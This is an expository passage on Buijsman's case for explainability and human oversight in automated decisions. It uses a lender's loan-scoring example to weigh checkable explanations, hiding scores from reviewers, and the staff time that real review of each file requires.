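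Buijsman argues that even people who care only about outcomes should favour explainability for many current systems, though they would have no reason to reject an opaque system that still led to better results. The evidence that explanations help is mixed. Common kinds of explanation, such as the importance of each input or a counterfactual, made little or no difference to people's performance in studies. Buijsman thinks this is because these explanations don't make the systems understandable. In support of this view, a few studies found that explanations designed to make the output easier to check did reduce overreliance. For example, a loan officer would find "missed payments: −60 points" hard to check, but could check a list of the two accounts involved, with their addresses, in a minute.

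The studies offer stronger evidence that human oversight often fails than that explanations fix it. Buijsman accordingly asks only that people can explain the final decision, not that every system be explainable. An organisation can achieve this by not showing those people the software's output. One health insurer lets software approve claims that score highly enough, and an employee reviews the rest without any help from AI, so every rejection comes from a person who can explain it.

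The lender could do the same by approving every score of 500 or more automatically and sending the rest to loan officers who don't see the score. An officer who has to form her own view of the applicant has more reason to look at the accounts than one who only has to confirm a score of 470. She could still miss the stray payment if her file contained only the number 2. She would also need authority to approve the loan without persuading a manager.

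She would also need time. Reviewing 5,000 files a year at half an hour each takes 2,500 hours, or about one and a half full-time jobs. If the lender assigns only half a job to it, each file gets about ten minutes. That may be long enough to notice that the phone account has a different address, but probably not to contact the phone company to find out whose account it is.
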